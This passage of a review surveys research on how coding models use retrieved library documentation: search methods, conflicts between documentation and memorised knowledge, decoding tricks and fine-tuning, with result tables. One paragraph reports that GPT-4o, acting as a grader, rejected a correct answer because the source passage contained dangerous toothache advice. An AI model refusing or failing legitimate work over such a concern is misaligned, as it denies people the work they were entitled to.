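| Tool | BM25 | BM25, reranked | Combined | Combined, reranked | Combined, searching with the answer's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 47.5% | 58.7% | 70.0% | 72.9% | 88.1% |
| Yolo | 34.2% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 73.3% | 87.6% |
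| Laravel | 60.2% | 72.9% | 74.8% | 67.1% | 88.8% |
| Angular | 55.1% | 64.7% | 71.9% | 64.1% | 88.1% |
| Godot | 26.8% | 40.7% | 55.0% | 62.7% | 81.4% |

Combining methods helps with every tool, and by this measure the combination beat each of its four methods alone. Presumably the methods make different mistakes, so a page that one ranks low can still be retrieved because another ranks it high.

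For the last column, the researchers searched with the answer's essential facts instead of the question, which nobody with a real question could do. The index and the search methods stayed the same, but coverage rose by 14 to 26 points. BM25 on its own gained 24 to 45 points. Much of what the searches had missed could therefore be found with the right words. The test somewhat favours these searches, because the researchers dropped any question with a fact that none of their searches could support.

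If wording is the problem, a model could reword the request before the search. Thakur and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in two ways. When it split each question into sub-questions and they searched with those, the combined method's coverage rose for all five tools, by 1 to 10 points, but the change in recall over the first 50 results ranged from −4.5 to +5.2 points. When it wrote its own answer and they searched with that, coverage fell for four of the five tools, including a 14-point drop for Angular. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023 and many of the questions are newer, so these searches probably included outdated names.

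Splitting the request should matter more when a program needs several functions, because a single request would have to resemble several pages at once. The system of Ma and colleagues does a version of this by looking up each function it expects to need, but its search step had mixed results. It also shares a weakness with guessed answers, because a model that has never seen a library will list functions under the wrong names, and the search then has to match those names to the right pages.

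A reranker is a model that reorders search results by reading the request together with each candidate page and scoring the pair, so it can detect a mismatch such as "starts" in the request and "ends" on the page. Running it on every page in an index would be too slow, so a fast search usually picks the candidates first, 100 of them in this case. The reranker that Thakur and colleagues used, from the company Voyage AI, improved on BM25 for all five tools. When added to the stronger combined search, it helped with LangChain, Yolo and Godot but lowered coverage by about 8 points each for Laravel and Angular. They suspect that it handles some programming languages, such as Python, better than others, so it is worth testing a reranker on the library in question before adopting it.

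Better search does not always improve the final answer much. With 20 pieces from the combined search, GPT-4.1's answers contained 60% to 67% of the essential facts, depending on the tool. With pieces found using the answer's facts, they contained 4 to 7 percentage points more. However, GPT-4.1 already supplied 56% to 65% of the facts from memory, since its training data reaches June 2024, when the last of the questions appeared. Search quality would matter more for a private library, because the model could not rely on memory if the search failed.

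### What one vector cannot represent

Training cannot fix some failures of embedding search. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller and colleagues (2025) proved that for vectors with any fixed number of dimensions, there are sets of documents that no query can return together as its top results.

A search that compares vectors may be unable to return the right combination of documents. For example, three documents might be represented by the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and scored by multiplying each number by the request's. A positive request ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative one ranks them 1, 2, 3, so no request can make documents 1 and 3 the top two. Longer vectors allow more combinations, but the number of possible combinations grows with the collection and eventually exceeds what any given length allows.

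The proof starts from a table with a row for every request and a column for every document, with +1 marking relevant documents and −1 marking the rest. The scores that vectors of a given length can produce also form a table, whose rank, a measure of its complexity, cannot exceed that length. The sign-rank of the first table is the lowest rank of any table with the same pattern of plus and minus signs, and it roughly determines how short the vectors can be while still scoring relevant documents above irrelevant ones.

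Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a test with deliberately simple texts, to go with their proof. In *No More K-means* (2026), three strong single-vector models found less than 5% of LIMIT's relevant documents in their first five results. The paper's own multi-vector method found 78.6%. It keeps a separate vector for each token of a text and matches the request against them token by token. Garg and Shiragur later proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) that for some collections, single vectors would need to be exponentially long to rank every relevant document above the others, while multi-vector representations of modest size can do it.

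These limits may not explain the everyday failures. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites later work that found geometry is not the main difficulty even in LIMIT, and reports that on realistic tests embedding models often perform far below what their document vectors would allow. The difficulty in those tests is learning to turn a request into the right vector.

The theorem is hardly relevant to a task that needs one function, because it concerns combinations of documents. Two numbers per page are enough to retrieve any single page. If the pages sit at different points on a circle, a request with the same vector as `starts_with` will always return `starts_with` first. Search confuses similar pages because the network gives the request a slightly wrong vector, which better training could in principle fix. The theorem's limits could matter when a program needs several unrelated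 functions and one request has to retrieve an unusual combination of pages. Searching for each function separately avoids this problem.

### Putting the whole manual in the prompt

Search may be unnecessary for a small library, because many current models accept prompts of a million tokens. The pages that Chen and colleagues used total about 37,000 tokens for GeoPandas and 68,000 for Polars, and both would fit easily. They cover only the functions tested, so the complete manuals are longer, but they would probably still fit.

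Larger collections do not fit in a model's context window. The Angular collection in *FreshStack* has 117,000 pieces of up to 2,048 tokens, and would come to more than 23 million tokens even if the pieces averaged only 200. When everything does fit, sending it all costs more. Five Polars pages take up about 1,000 tokens, and sending every Polars page instead makes the documentation in each request about 66 times as long, though providers often charge less for text that a model has processed before.

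More text can also make answers worse. Misra and colleagues ran 19 models with one retrieved page and again with three. The longer prompts contained more of the right pages, and 12 models improved, but six did worse and one stayed the same. Some of the losses were large, with the score of Liquid AI's LFM 40B falling from 30.8% to 20.7%. In the distraction cases of Chen and colleagues, removing four other pages was often enough to turn a failure into a pass. A whole manual would add far more than four pages, including the near-twin of every function the model might need.

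The models in these experiments are mostly small or older, and the strongest models of late 2026 are probably much harder to distract. None of the experiments gave a model a library's complete documentation. For a small library and a strong model, the full manual may well work better than a search that misses the right page for a third of requests, though someone would still have to choose the manual for the right release.

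## What happens when the documentation contradicts what the model remembers?

Even when the search returns the right page for the right release, the model may write the old call it learned in training. Researchers call this disagreement between the text in the prompt and the knowledge in the weights a context-memory conflict. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (2024) also describes inter-context conflicts, where passages in the prompt contradict each other, and intra-memory conflicts, where the model's own knowledge is inconsistent.

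A library change can produce all three kinds of conflict. With seaborn's `violinplot`, the model tends to recall `bw`, which the current documentation advises against. If the search also returns the page from an older release, the two pages contradict each other. The model may also have learned conflicting versions of the call. A new function creates less conflict because the model has learned nothing about it, but a familiar function with a similar name can still interfere.

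### Real updates to eight libraries

*When LLMs Lag Behind* tested how often models follow documentation that contradicts what they remember. The researchers collected release notes published after December 2023 for eight popular Python libraries, including NumPy, Pandas and SciPy, and chose 11 models trained on earlier data. GPT-5-mini extracted the changes from the notes, and two of the researchers checked them. This left 270 changes: 45 deprecated functions with a recommended replacement, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. Of the 270, 118 came from SciPy.

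For each change, the models had to write a short, complete program demonstrating the updated function. The prompt contained either a brief description of the change or the description and the full documentation. GPT-5-mini judged whether each program made any use of the change. The researchers then ran the programs that did, using the library version that introduced the change.

The documentation raised both the share of programs that adopted the change and the share that ran, though a third still failed. The table breaks the results down by kind of change, and its last three columns show how many of all the programs both adopted the change and ran.

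| Kind of change | Adopted, description only | Adopted, with documentation | Adopted and ran, description only | Adopted and ran, with documentation | Adopted and ran, with documentation, reasoning and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated (45) | 59% | 95% | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modified (128) | 77% | 87% | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New (97) | 88% | 97% | 33% | 61% | 73% |

When given documentation, the models did worst on modified functions. This is consistent with interference from memory, because the models know the old versions well and often only one argument has changed. Deprecated functions are easier, since the replacement is often one the models already know, such as `numpy.histogram` in place of `scipy.histogram`.

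The comparison does not prove that conflict is the cause, because the three groups contain different functions and the experiment never tested a page that agreed with the model's memory. About half of the crashes under the most helpful prompt were also unrelated to the update. Still, Liang and colleagues' test with Rust supports conflict as an explanation, since models did better on unchanged functions than on changed ones.

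Adding the documentation did not help every model. GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the 11 overall, wrote 94 working programs for the 128 modified functions from the descriptions alone and 87 with the documentation as well.

The last column shows the results when the prompt also asked the model to reason before writing and then to check its program for deprecated functions, invented arguments and invalid code. The share of adopting programs that ran rose from 66.4% to 73.9%, a gain of 7.5 points (the paper's figure of 11.33% is the relative increase). Reasoning before writing contributed about 1.5 points and the check about 6. The gain varied widely between models. On new functions, DeepSeek's four reasoning models improved from 44% to 71%, while the other seven models improved only from 75% to 77%.

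Checking seems to catch faulty code but have little effect on whether the model follows the documentation. On modified functions, the share of programs that adopted the change rose only from 87.1% to 87.7%.

These tests were easier than ordinary programming in that the prompt specified which function to use, but the models are all old or small by the standards of late 2026.

### Two findings that seem to clash

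Research on factual questions has studied the same conflict for longer, and its best-known results appear to contradict each other.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested versions of T5, an early Google language model, that they had trained further to answer questions accompanied by a passage containing the answer. They replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name, usually of the same type. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but when asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

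They considered only questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and defined the memorization ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original name and p_s is the share that give the substitute. A model that gives the original 30% of the time, the substitute 50% and something else 20% has a ratio of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The model trained on Natural Questions returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion weights.

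Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping a name in a passage makes it too odd to believe. They asked eight models, including GPT-4, for an answer and supporting background, then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. To make sure the original answer was firmly in memory, they dropped any question where the model changed its answer after reading its own background. When the fluent passage was the only evidence, the models were highly receptive to it.

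The same study also tried the older method of changing only the name in a passage. Given a passage stating that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, ChatGPT still named Washington D.C. as the capital. Models often kept their remembered answer in such cases, but mostly followed a passage that was coherent throughout. When the prompt included passages supporting both answers, they tended to choose the one that matched their memory.

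### One explanation, and how well it holds up

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that models kept to their memory 47% of the time in work by Longpre and colleagues, but followed the text about 96% of the time in work by Xie and colleagues. The 47% is a rough summary at best, because the results of Longpre and colleagues varied widely with the training data.

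The paper argues that experiments have mixed up three situations. If a model receives only a document and a question, the quality of the document matters most. If the model's own answer is also under consideration, for example because the model has already stated it, how well the model knows the fact matters most. If the instructions specify which source to use, they largely determine the outcome.

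To test this, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 short factual questions, pairing each question with one sentence containing a false answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." In one condition, the sentence came directly before the question. In another, the model answered the question first, and the next message presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

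| Model | Sentence before the question | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer nearly every time. The results support the claim that the situation matters a great deal, but DeepSeek's 53.4% in another condition overstates its resistance, because a quarter of its answers there followed neither source.

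Prior knowledge also made the models less likely to switch, as predicted. After answering, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects but only 71.0% of those about famous ones, and Llama did so on 84.6% and 53.8%. However, the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without any document, so in many cases they had no correct memory for the document to contradict. Unlike Xie and colleagues, the researcher did not screen for firm beliefs.

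The experiments do not test the explanation for the original clash, because every false statement was a single flat assertion and they never compare a coherent passage with a clumsy one. The best evidence on that point is still the comparison by Xie and colleagues, who used both kinds of passage on the same models. Using the same models matters because the two older studies also differ in other ways, such as how their models were trained. *Three Regimes* also describes two findings as a disagreement between two groups, but both come from Xie and colleagues, since the reference it gives for the other group leads to their paper.

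If the explanation is right, a coding request with one documentation page attached is close to the favourable case, because the page is coherent and the prompt usually asks the model to follow it. Editing an existing file is probably harder. If the file is full of old calls, the prompt contains evidence for both the old behaviour and the new, and Xie and colleagues found that models tend to keep to their memory when they see both. Wang and colleagues found that models copy the style of the surrounding code, which suggests the same, though their prompts contained no documentation.

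### Telling the model which source to use

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) report a less reassuring result in *Task Matters* than the perfect compliance with "only the document", which had suggested a simple remedy. They identified each model's beliefs by asking in several ways and keeping only consistent answers. They then supplied passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. For example, the absurd passage about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, attributed them to a witch's dance party among tiny aliens.

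The researchers told six models to answer from the passage alone, regardless of what they had learned in training. All six did worse when the passage contradicted that knowledge. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and the researchers added in an update, had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with ones that agreed with its knowledge. That gap reflects how the model handles absurd claims, and documentation for a changed function isn't absurd. But plausible contradictions also lowered scores, and the overall pattern held when the instructions were worded more strongly or weakly.

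The two studies differ in what the model had to do. Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence document states the answer outright, so the model only has to repeat it. Sun and colleagues included a similar task, copying a sentence from the passage, and found that conflict made almost no difference there. The large losses came in tasks where the model had to interpret the passage, write an explanation and choose among four answers.

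Writing code from documentation lies somewhere in between. A model can copy an example call almost word for word, but it has to work out the call itself from a description. This may be another reason examples helped much more than descriptions in the experiments on the parts of a page, although nobody has tested whether examples also reduce conflict.

Repeating the passage in the prompt helped models follow it. This worked as well as or better than explaining why the passage disagrees with the common view, though Sun and colleagues had expected the explanation to be more persuasive. A programmer could easily try this with a documentation page.

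The same bias affects models that grade other models' answers. When GPT-4o judged whether answers matched a reference, its agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case it rejected an answer that matched both the passage and the reference, because the passage contained dangerous advice about toothache. A grader that remembers the old version of a function could similarly reject correct code that uses the new one.

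### Two signals inside the model

Research on the inner workings of models partly explains the competition between the documentation and the model's memory. Attention heads are components that bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is writing. Studies cited both by Jeripity Venkata and by Sun and colleagues found that some heads mainly bring in information from the prompt, while others mainly bring in facts learned in training. The division is not strict, but researchers have shifted models towards one source or the other by switching off selected heads.

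Other components, called feed-forward layers, process each position separately. According to work that Jeripity Venkata describes, errors arise when these layers add too much stored knowledge, or when the heads that copy from the prompt lose information from it. All these contributions add up to one set of scores for the next token.

The more confident a model is in an outdated call, the more the documentation has to shift the odds to change its answer. Suppose that, without documentation, a model gives the old call a probability of 0.95 and the new call 0.05, or odds of 19 to 1 for the old call. With the page in the prompt, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The page has divided the odds by almost 13, but the old call is still more likely. If the model had started at 0.80 and 0.20, the same reduction in odds would give the new call a probability of 0.76.

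These numbers are invented, and real models may not shift by the same factor each time. The studies of attention heads used short factual answers, so it is uncertain how far their account applies to library code.

### Amplifying the documentation

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use the comparison between the two sets of probabilities to change the output. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model with and without the text at each step and increases the difference:

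p_new(y) ∝ p(y | c, x)^(1+a) / p(y | x)^a

Here x is the request, c the retrieved text and y a possible next token. The constant a sets the strength, and ∝ means the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. With a = 0, the model behaves as usual.

If each call is a single token and a = 1, the probabilities from the example give the new call a score of 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.2 and the old call 0.60² / 0.95 = 0.38. After rescaling, the new call has a probability of 3.2 / 3.58 = 0.89. The method has applied the page's effect on the odds a second time. Any value of a above about 0.16 would have made the new call more likely than the old one.

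Shi and colleagues report that their method improved the factual accuracy of summaries by Meta's LLaMA by 14.3% without further training. The method needs the model's probabilities for all tokens at every step, so it suits models that users run themselves but not most commercial services.

It also amplifies the effect of irrelevant text. Suppose an irrelevant page lowers the probability of the correct call from 0.90 to 0.70. The model would still choose the correct call, but setting a = 1 lowers that probability to 0.38, and the model chooses the wrong one.

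Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*. The table shows accuracy on NQ-Swap, where the passages contain swapped answers, and on TriviaQA, an ordinary question set.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B, NQ-Swap | Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
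| Ordinary output | 36.5% | 81.4% | 47.2% | 88.6% |
| Context-aware decoding | 47.5% | 58.5% | 56.0% | 55.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 54.2% | 83.9% | 65.3% | 88.0% |

Context-aware decoding gained 9 to 11 points on tests where the text contradicted the model's memory, but lost 23 to 33 points on tests with no deliberate conflict. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of the loss by first using a small classifier to predict whether there is a conflict, based on how much attention the model gives the text. If the classifier predicts no conflict, the model writes normally. Otherwise, their method amplifies the text's influence, more strongly when the model gives the text less attention. None of these tests involved code.

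### When the text is wrong

Models can also rely too heavily on retrieved text. Jeripity Venkata cites a study in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made models abandon answers they could otherwise give in more than 60% of cases. Plausible errors do the most damage. Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to ignore the supplied passage and answer from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2 when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8 when the passage was absurd, and 33.7 when the passage was plausible but contradicted it.

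*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) presents Knowledgeable-R1, a training method for this problem. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. The model answers each question once from memory and once with retrieved text. The method then scores the answer from memory as a response to the prompt that includes the text. If that answer is correct and the one based on the text is wrong, training makes the model more likely to give the correct answer despite the text. Because retrieved text is usually helpful, training would soon favour answers based on it over answers from memory, so the method reduces the penalty for wrong answers from memory.

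Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, present TRACE, a method that trains a model on records of its debates with a stronger one. The model proposes an answer, the stronger one criticises it, and a third decides when to stop, after at most five rounds. The records show which wrong answers the model was prone to give and when it switched away from a correct one. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and those wrong ones less likely. The debate takes place only during training, so it adds no computation when the model is later used.

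The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on invented variations of factual questions. When a multi-step question comes with wrong text, only one step of the evidence is false.

| Method | One step, correct text | One step, wrong text | Several steps, correct text | Several steps, wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, no text | 31.7% | 32.3% | 27.7% | 25.9% |
| Text in the prompt, no training | 74.4% | 11.3% | 65.7% | 13.5% |
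| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 80.0% | 26.0% | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9% | 29.4% | 75.1% | 43.9% |
| TRACE | 86.9% | 37.5% | 90.9% | 47.6% |

Wrong text cut the untrained model's score to a half or a third of its score with no text. Both training methods recovered all or most of the loss, and TRACE also made better use of correct text.

Some of the gain must come from something other than choosing the better source. A model that ignored wrong text perfectly would score the same as it does with no text, but both methods score far above that on the multi-step questions. The true parts of the evidence probably helped, and training may have taught the models to phrase answers as the test expects. The test counts only exact matches, and Huang and colleagues found that their models often stopped too early, for example writing "Consor" instead of "Consort of the United Kingdom".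 Removing the part of their training that discourages this lowered the average score from 65.5% to 61.4%, while removing the debates lowered it to 62.8%. The scores for the other methods match those in the Knowledgeable-R1 paper to the last decimal, so Huang and colleagues probably did not rerun them.

### Which error costs more

A system can fail by keeping an outdated memory when the retrieved text is right, or by following the text when it is wrong. Reducing one error often increases the other. On multi-step questions where memory was right and the text wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 raised accuracy from 46.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 79.6%. Where memory was wrong and the text right, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.1%.

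Which model is better therefore depends on how often the text is wrong. Let w be the share of conflicts in which the text is wrong, counting only conflicts where exactly one source is right. Knowledgeable-R1 is better when 33.1 × w > 3.1 × (1 − w), or when w is above roughly 9%. For web search results, w could plausibly be higher than that.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, try to avoid the trade-off by detecting the conflict. Their system gives the model three scores: how closely the text matches the question's subject, whether the text and the question agree on the facts, and how likely the model is to know the answer itself. Compared with ordinary prompting, it reduced the rate at which misleading text overrode the model's knowledge by 29.3 points.

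They also derive how much a detector's mistakes cost. Suppose that retrieved text is misleading with probability ρ, that the detector misses a misleading text with probability α, and that the model's error rate is ζ when it is misled unnoticed and ε otherwise. The increase in the error rate is then:

Δ = ρ · α · (ζ − ε)

If a fifth of the texts are misleading, the detector misses a tenth of those, and the model's error rate rises from 20% to 80% on the ones it misses, the system makes 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.012 more errors per question, or 1.2 per hundred. This is a favourable estimate because it assumes that warning the model about a conflict brings its error rate back to ε (20% here), so that false alarms add no errors.

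Library documentation is generally more reliable than the open web. The maintainers' page for the installed release is right far more often than not, and when it contradicts the model, the model's memory is usually out of date. Training a model to resist retrieved text would therefore do more harm than good here, while repeating the page in the prompt or increasing its influence on the output should help.

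The advantage disappears if the index mixes releases, because a page from the wrong release is fluent, official and plausible. It resembles the passages that misled GPT-5.2 more than the absurd ones that the model often resisted. For instance, if a programmer has to stay on an old version of seaborn, the model may remember the correct call while the search returns the newer one. Filtering the index by release prevents this conflict.

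## Why does a model with the right documentation still write wrong code, and does training help?

Conflict with memory cannot be the whole explanation, because models also misuse libraries they remember almost nothing about. *To See is Not to Master*, from March 2026, tested this with ndonnx and numba-cuda, both released in June 2024. The researchers asked three small models for the signatures of the libraries' functions, and the best of them gave an exact answer 0.2% of the time for ndonnx and 7.3% for numba-cuda.

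Programmers wrote 169 tasks for ndonnx and 187 for numba-cuda. Most tasks need several functions working together, with an average of 4.6 for ndonnx and 6.7 for numba-cuda. About nine tests check each answer. In the oracle condition, the prompt contained the signature and description of every function the task required.

On numba-cuda, this helped only a little. The share of tasks solved rose from 35.9% to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, and from 30.0% to 39.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. The gains on ndonnx were larger, from 28.0% to 48.6% for Llama and from 27.2% to 37.9% for DeepSeek-V3, but neither model solved half of the tasks for either library.

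Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, repeated the test with other models and found the same contrast. With the specifications, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved from 24.3% to 51.5% on ndonnx, but only from 52.9% to 53.5% on numba-cuda. They noticed that many numba-cuda tasks contain strong hints, so a larger model can solve some of them if it already knows CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The tasks it fails are probably hard for reasons other than missing documentation. The ndonnx results are therefore a better guide to how much specifications can help with an unknown library.

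### Choosing, ordering and combining calls

*To See is Not to Master* describes two failures in detail, both by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small model. One task was to multiply every element of an array by a number. The prompt described `ndonnx.multiply` and said that at least one of its inputs must be an ndonnx array. It also described `ndonnx.asarray`, which converts ordinary data into such an array. The model wrote `ndonnx.multiply(x, gain)` without first converting either input, so the program stopped with an error even though the prompt contained the information needed to avoid it.

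The other task was to divide one array by another and substitute a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. The function `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)` returns `a` where `cond` is true and `b` elsewhere. The model wrote `ndonnx.where(y == 0)`, which fails because two arguments are missing. A correct two-line solution would not have needed this call, because `y == 0` is already the condition. On the next line, the model called the same function with all three arguments. NumPy's `where` accepts a single argument, so the model may have been reusing a pattern from a library it had memorised.

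Mistakes like the `where` call are fairly rare. The researchers found that when three small models had the specifications in the prompt, about 2.6% of their calls to either library broke a signature. On ndonnx, calls to functions that don't exist fell from 26.3% to 1.6%. But the programs used only about half of the functions the tasks required. This figure overstates the problem, because a program can sometimes do without one of those functions. But it still suggests that the models more often failed to identify a function they needed than called one wrongly.

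Li and colleagues give examples of larger mistakes under the same condition. One program, which had to rescale each row of a table, computed one value per row but combined those values with data in a different layout, so it divided by the wrong numbers. Another had to scale each row to a given mean but used the row's sum as its mean. Every call in the second program was valid, and documentation for individual functions would not have prevented the error.

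Ma and colleagues found similar crashes in generated neural networks. In one program, a layer expected 512 × 7 × 7 = 25,088 numbers and received 512 × 28 × 28 = 401,408. Python reported the error where the data reached the layer, but the wrong number was in an earlier line. Their repair system runs the program, records the size of the data at each step, and traces the mismatch back to the call that caused it. The model then rewrites that call's arguments using the recorded sizes.

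### Why *NovelAPIBench* reports higher scores

The main model in *NovelAPIBench*, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, solved 71.4% of the tasks when the prompt contained everything about the right function. It solved 46.9% when the prompt contained only the signature and description, and much of the difference comes from the examples. *To See is Not to Master* also supplied only the signature and description. The same model scored 52.6% on its ndonnx tasks, so the two benchmarks roughly agree, although it scored only 25.0% on numba-cuda.

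The tasks are also simpler, because each has a single target function. If a model got each call right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on only 62% of tasks that need 4.6 calls and 49% of those that need 6.7.

The researchers also removed tasks that GPT-5-mini could not solve with the documentation. For the main model, this filter and a check for unstable tests cut the set from 2,145 tasks to 1,670. If the model had failed all the removed tasks, its score would have been about 56%. It would probably have solved some of them, so a fair figure is between 56% and 71%.

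Examples do not always beat specifications on harder tasks. *To See is Not to Master* also gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B four solved tasks similar to the request in place of the specifications. The model solved 31.0% of the numba-cuda tasks with these examples and 25.0% with the exact specifications. On the ndonnx tasks, it solved 41.9% with the examples and 52.6% with the exact specifications.

### Training on other functions

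If models lack skill at using documentation, training might help. *NovelAPIBench* tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 1,502 tasks about 722 functions, then testing it on 348 tasks about 178 other functions.

The researchers compared two kinds of fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model tasks with correct solutions and adjusts its weights to make those solutions more likely. Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning (RAFT), which Zhang, Patil and colleagues proposed in 2024, does the same with documentation in the prompt. In this experiment, four-fifths of the RAFT prompts held the material on the right function and on two unrelated ones, in random order. The other fifth left out the material on the right function.

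The researchers also tested knowledge editing, which inserts chosen facts into a model without general retraining. MEMIT calculates a direct change to the weights of a few layers. AlphaEdit allows only changes that should barely affect the model's other knowledge, and the researchers tested a variant that learns by ordinary training steps. GRACE keeps the original weights and stores a table of corrections, which it applies when the model's internal state resembles a stored one.

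| Method | No documentation | Full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| SFT | 2.3% | 82.8% |
| RAFT | 1.7% | 85.3% |
| GRACE | 0.3% | 70.1% |
| MEMIT | 1.7% | 72.1% |
| AlphaEdit variant | 1.1% | 75.6% |

Fine-tuning helped only when the documentation was in the prompt, which makes sense because nothing in the training described the test functions. The models had learned to use the documentation better. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote its own version of the function in 24 tasks, while each fine-tuned model did so once. SFT also corrected 16 of the 37 errors in the surrounding code, and RAFT corrected 24.

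Some of this gain may be specific to the benchmark. Because the test rejects home-made versions, a model can gain points by learning that it must call the library. That could account for up to 23 tasks, compared with net gains of 40 tasks for SFT and 49 for RAFT. The test functions also came from the same collection of libraries as the training functions, so the experiment does not show how well the skill transfers to a new library. The test supplied exactly the right documentation, so it did not measure whether RAFT's practice with irrelevant pages helps when the documentation comes from a real search.

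None of the editing methods improved significantly on the untrained model. The AlphaEdit variant's gain of 4.3 points could be due to chance. The test was a poor match for editing because the edits covered the training functions and the test covered others, so we can't tell from it whether an edit could teach a model one changed signature.

In a further SFT experiment, researchers trained the model on two tasks for each function and tested it on a third. After longer and more intensive training, the model solved 97.4% of its training tasks but only 19.5% of the new ones without documentation. The untrained model solved 65.6% with the documentation in the prompt. Training on a function was therefore much less useful than having its documentation, at least with two tasks per function.

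### Training on version changes

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, trained models to rewrite old code when given a description of a library update. They collected updates from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy, Pandas and PyTorch. For each update, GPT-4 wrote two pieces of code that do the same thing, one with the old function and one with the new, and human experts checked them. This produced about 2,000 training examples.

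The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a program scores eight of the model's answers to each prompt. An answer that is not valid Python scores −2. Any other answer scores

3.5 × s − 1.5

where s is its similarity to the expert-checked code, from 0 to 1. An answer with a similarity of 0.8 scores 1.3, and a perfect match scores 2. There is also a point for following the required format and a penalty for failing to. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the gain on the final test shrank from 7.4 points to 1.1. If all eight answers are slightly wrong, an exact-match score treats them alike, and the model can't learn which was closest.

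*CodeUpdateArena* tests models on invented updates to 54 functions, so the models cannot have seen the updates in training. The prompts included the correct description of each update. The last column shows general programming ability, measured on tasks unrelated to updates.

| Model | Training | Tasks with updates | General programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | None | 67.3% | 84.1% |
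| | SFT | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| | ReCode, best version | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | None | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| | SFT | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| | ReCode, best version | 63.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | 75.7% | not reported |

Supervised fine-tuning does much worse in *ReCode* than in *NovelAPIBench*, probably because *ReCode* trained models to convert old code and then tested them on writing new programs, while *NovelAPIBench* trained and tested on the same kind of task. Models trained with reinforcement learning handled the change of task better and lost less general ability.

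Some of the gain from training came from the model paying attention to the update. In one task, the untrained model ignored a change to `math.sin` and got the unit of the angle wrong. The trained model often corrected mistakes of this kind. Most of the remaining errors were unrelated to updates. For example, one model failed to write a pendulum simulation because it got the physics wrong.

### Training on one library

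PriCoder, the method in *To See is Not to Master*, trains a model on the library it will use. The owner of a private library seldom has thousands of example programs, so the model writes its own training tasks, in four steps:

1. The model receives the specifications of one to five functions and writes a task and a solution that uses them. The selection favours functions that few accepted tasks cover so far.
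2. It receives two or three existing tasks and combines them into a new one that needs more functions.
3. A filter discards any solution that is not valid Python or fails tests that the model wrote for it. Another model then judges whether the task is realistic and the solution fits it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the tasks that remain, 20,000 for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

Simply asking a model for training tasks works less well. When the researchers tried this with DeepSeek-V3, 74% of the tasks used fewer than four functions and 46% of the solutions had obvious errors. The filter matters because the small models make many mistakes too. Depending on the model, only 15% to 44% of the valid Python solutions for ndonnx passed their tests.

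The table shows the share of tasks solved with one answer. "Search" means the prompt contained ten retrieved functions, and "specifications" means the oracle condition.

| Library and model | No help | Search | Specifications | PriCoder | PriCoder and search | PriCoder and specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ndonnx, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 20.4% | 15.0% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 46.8% | 55.4% |
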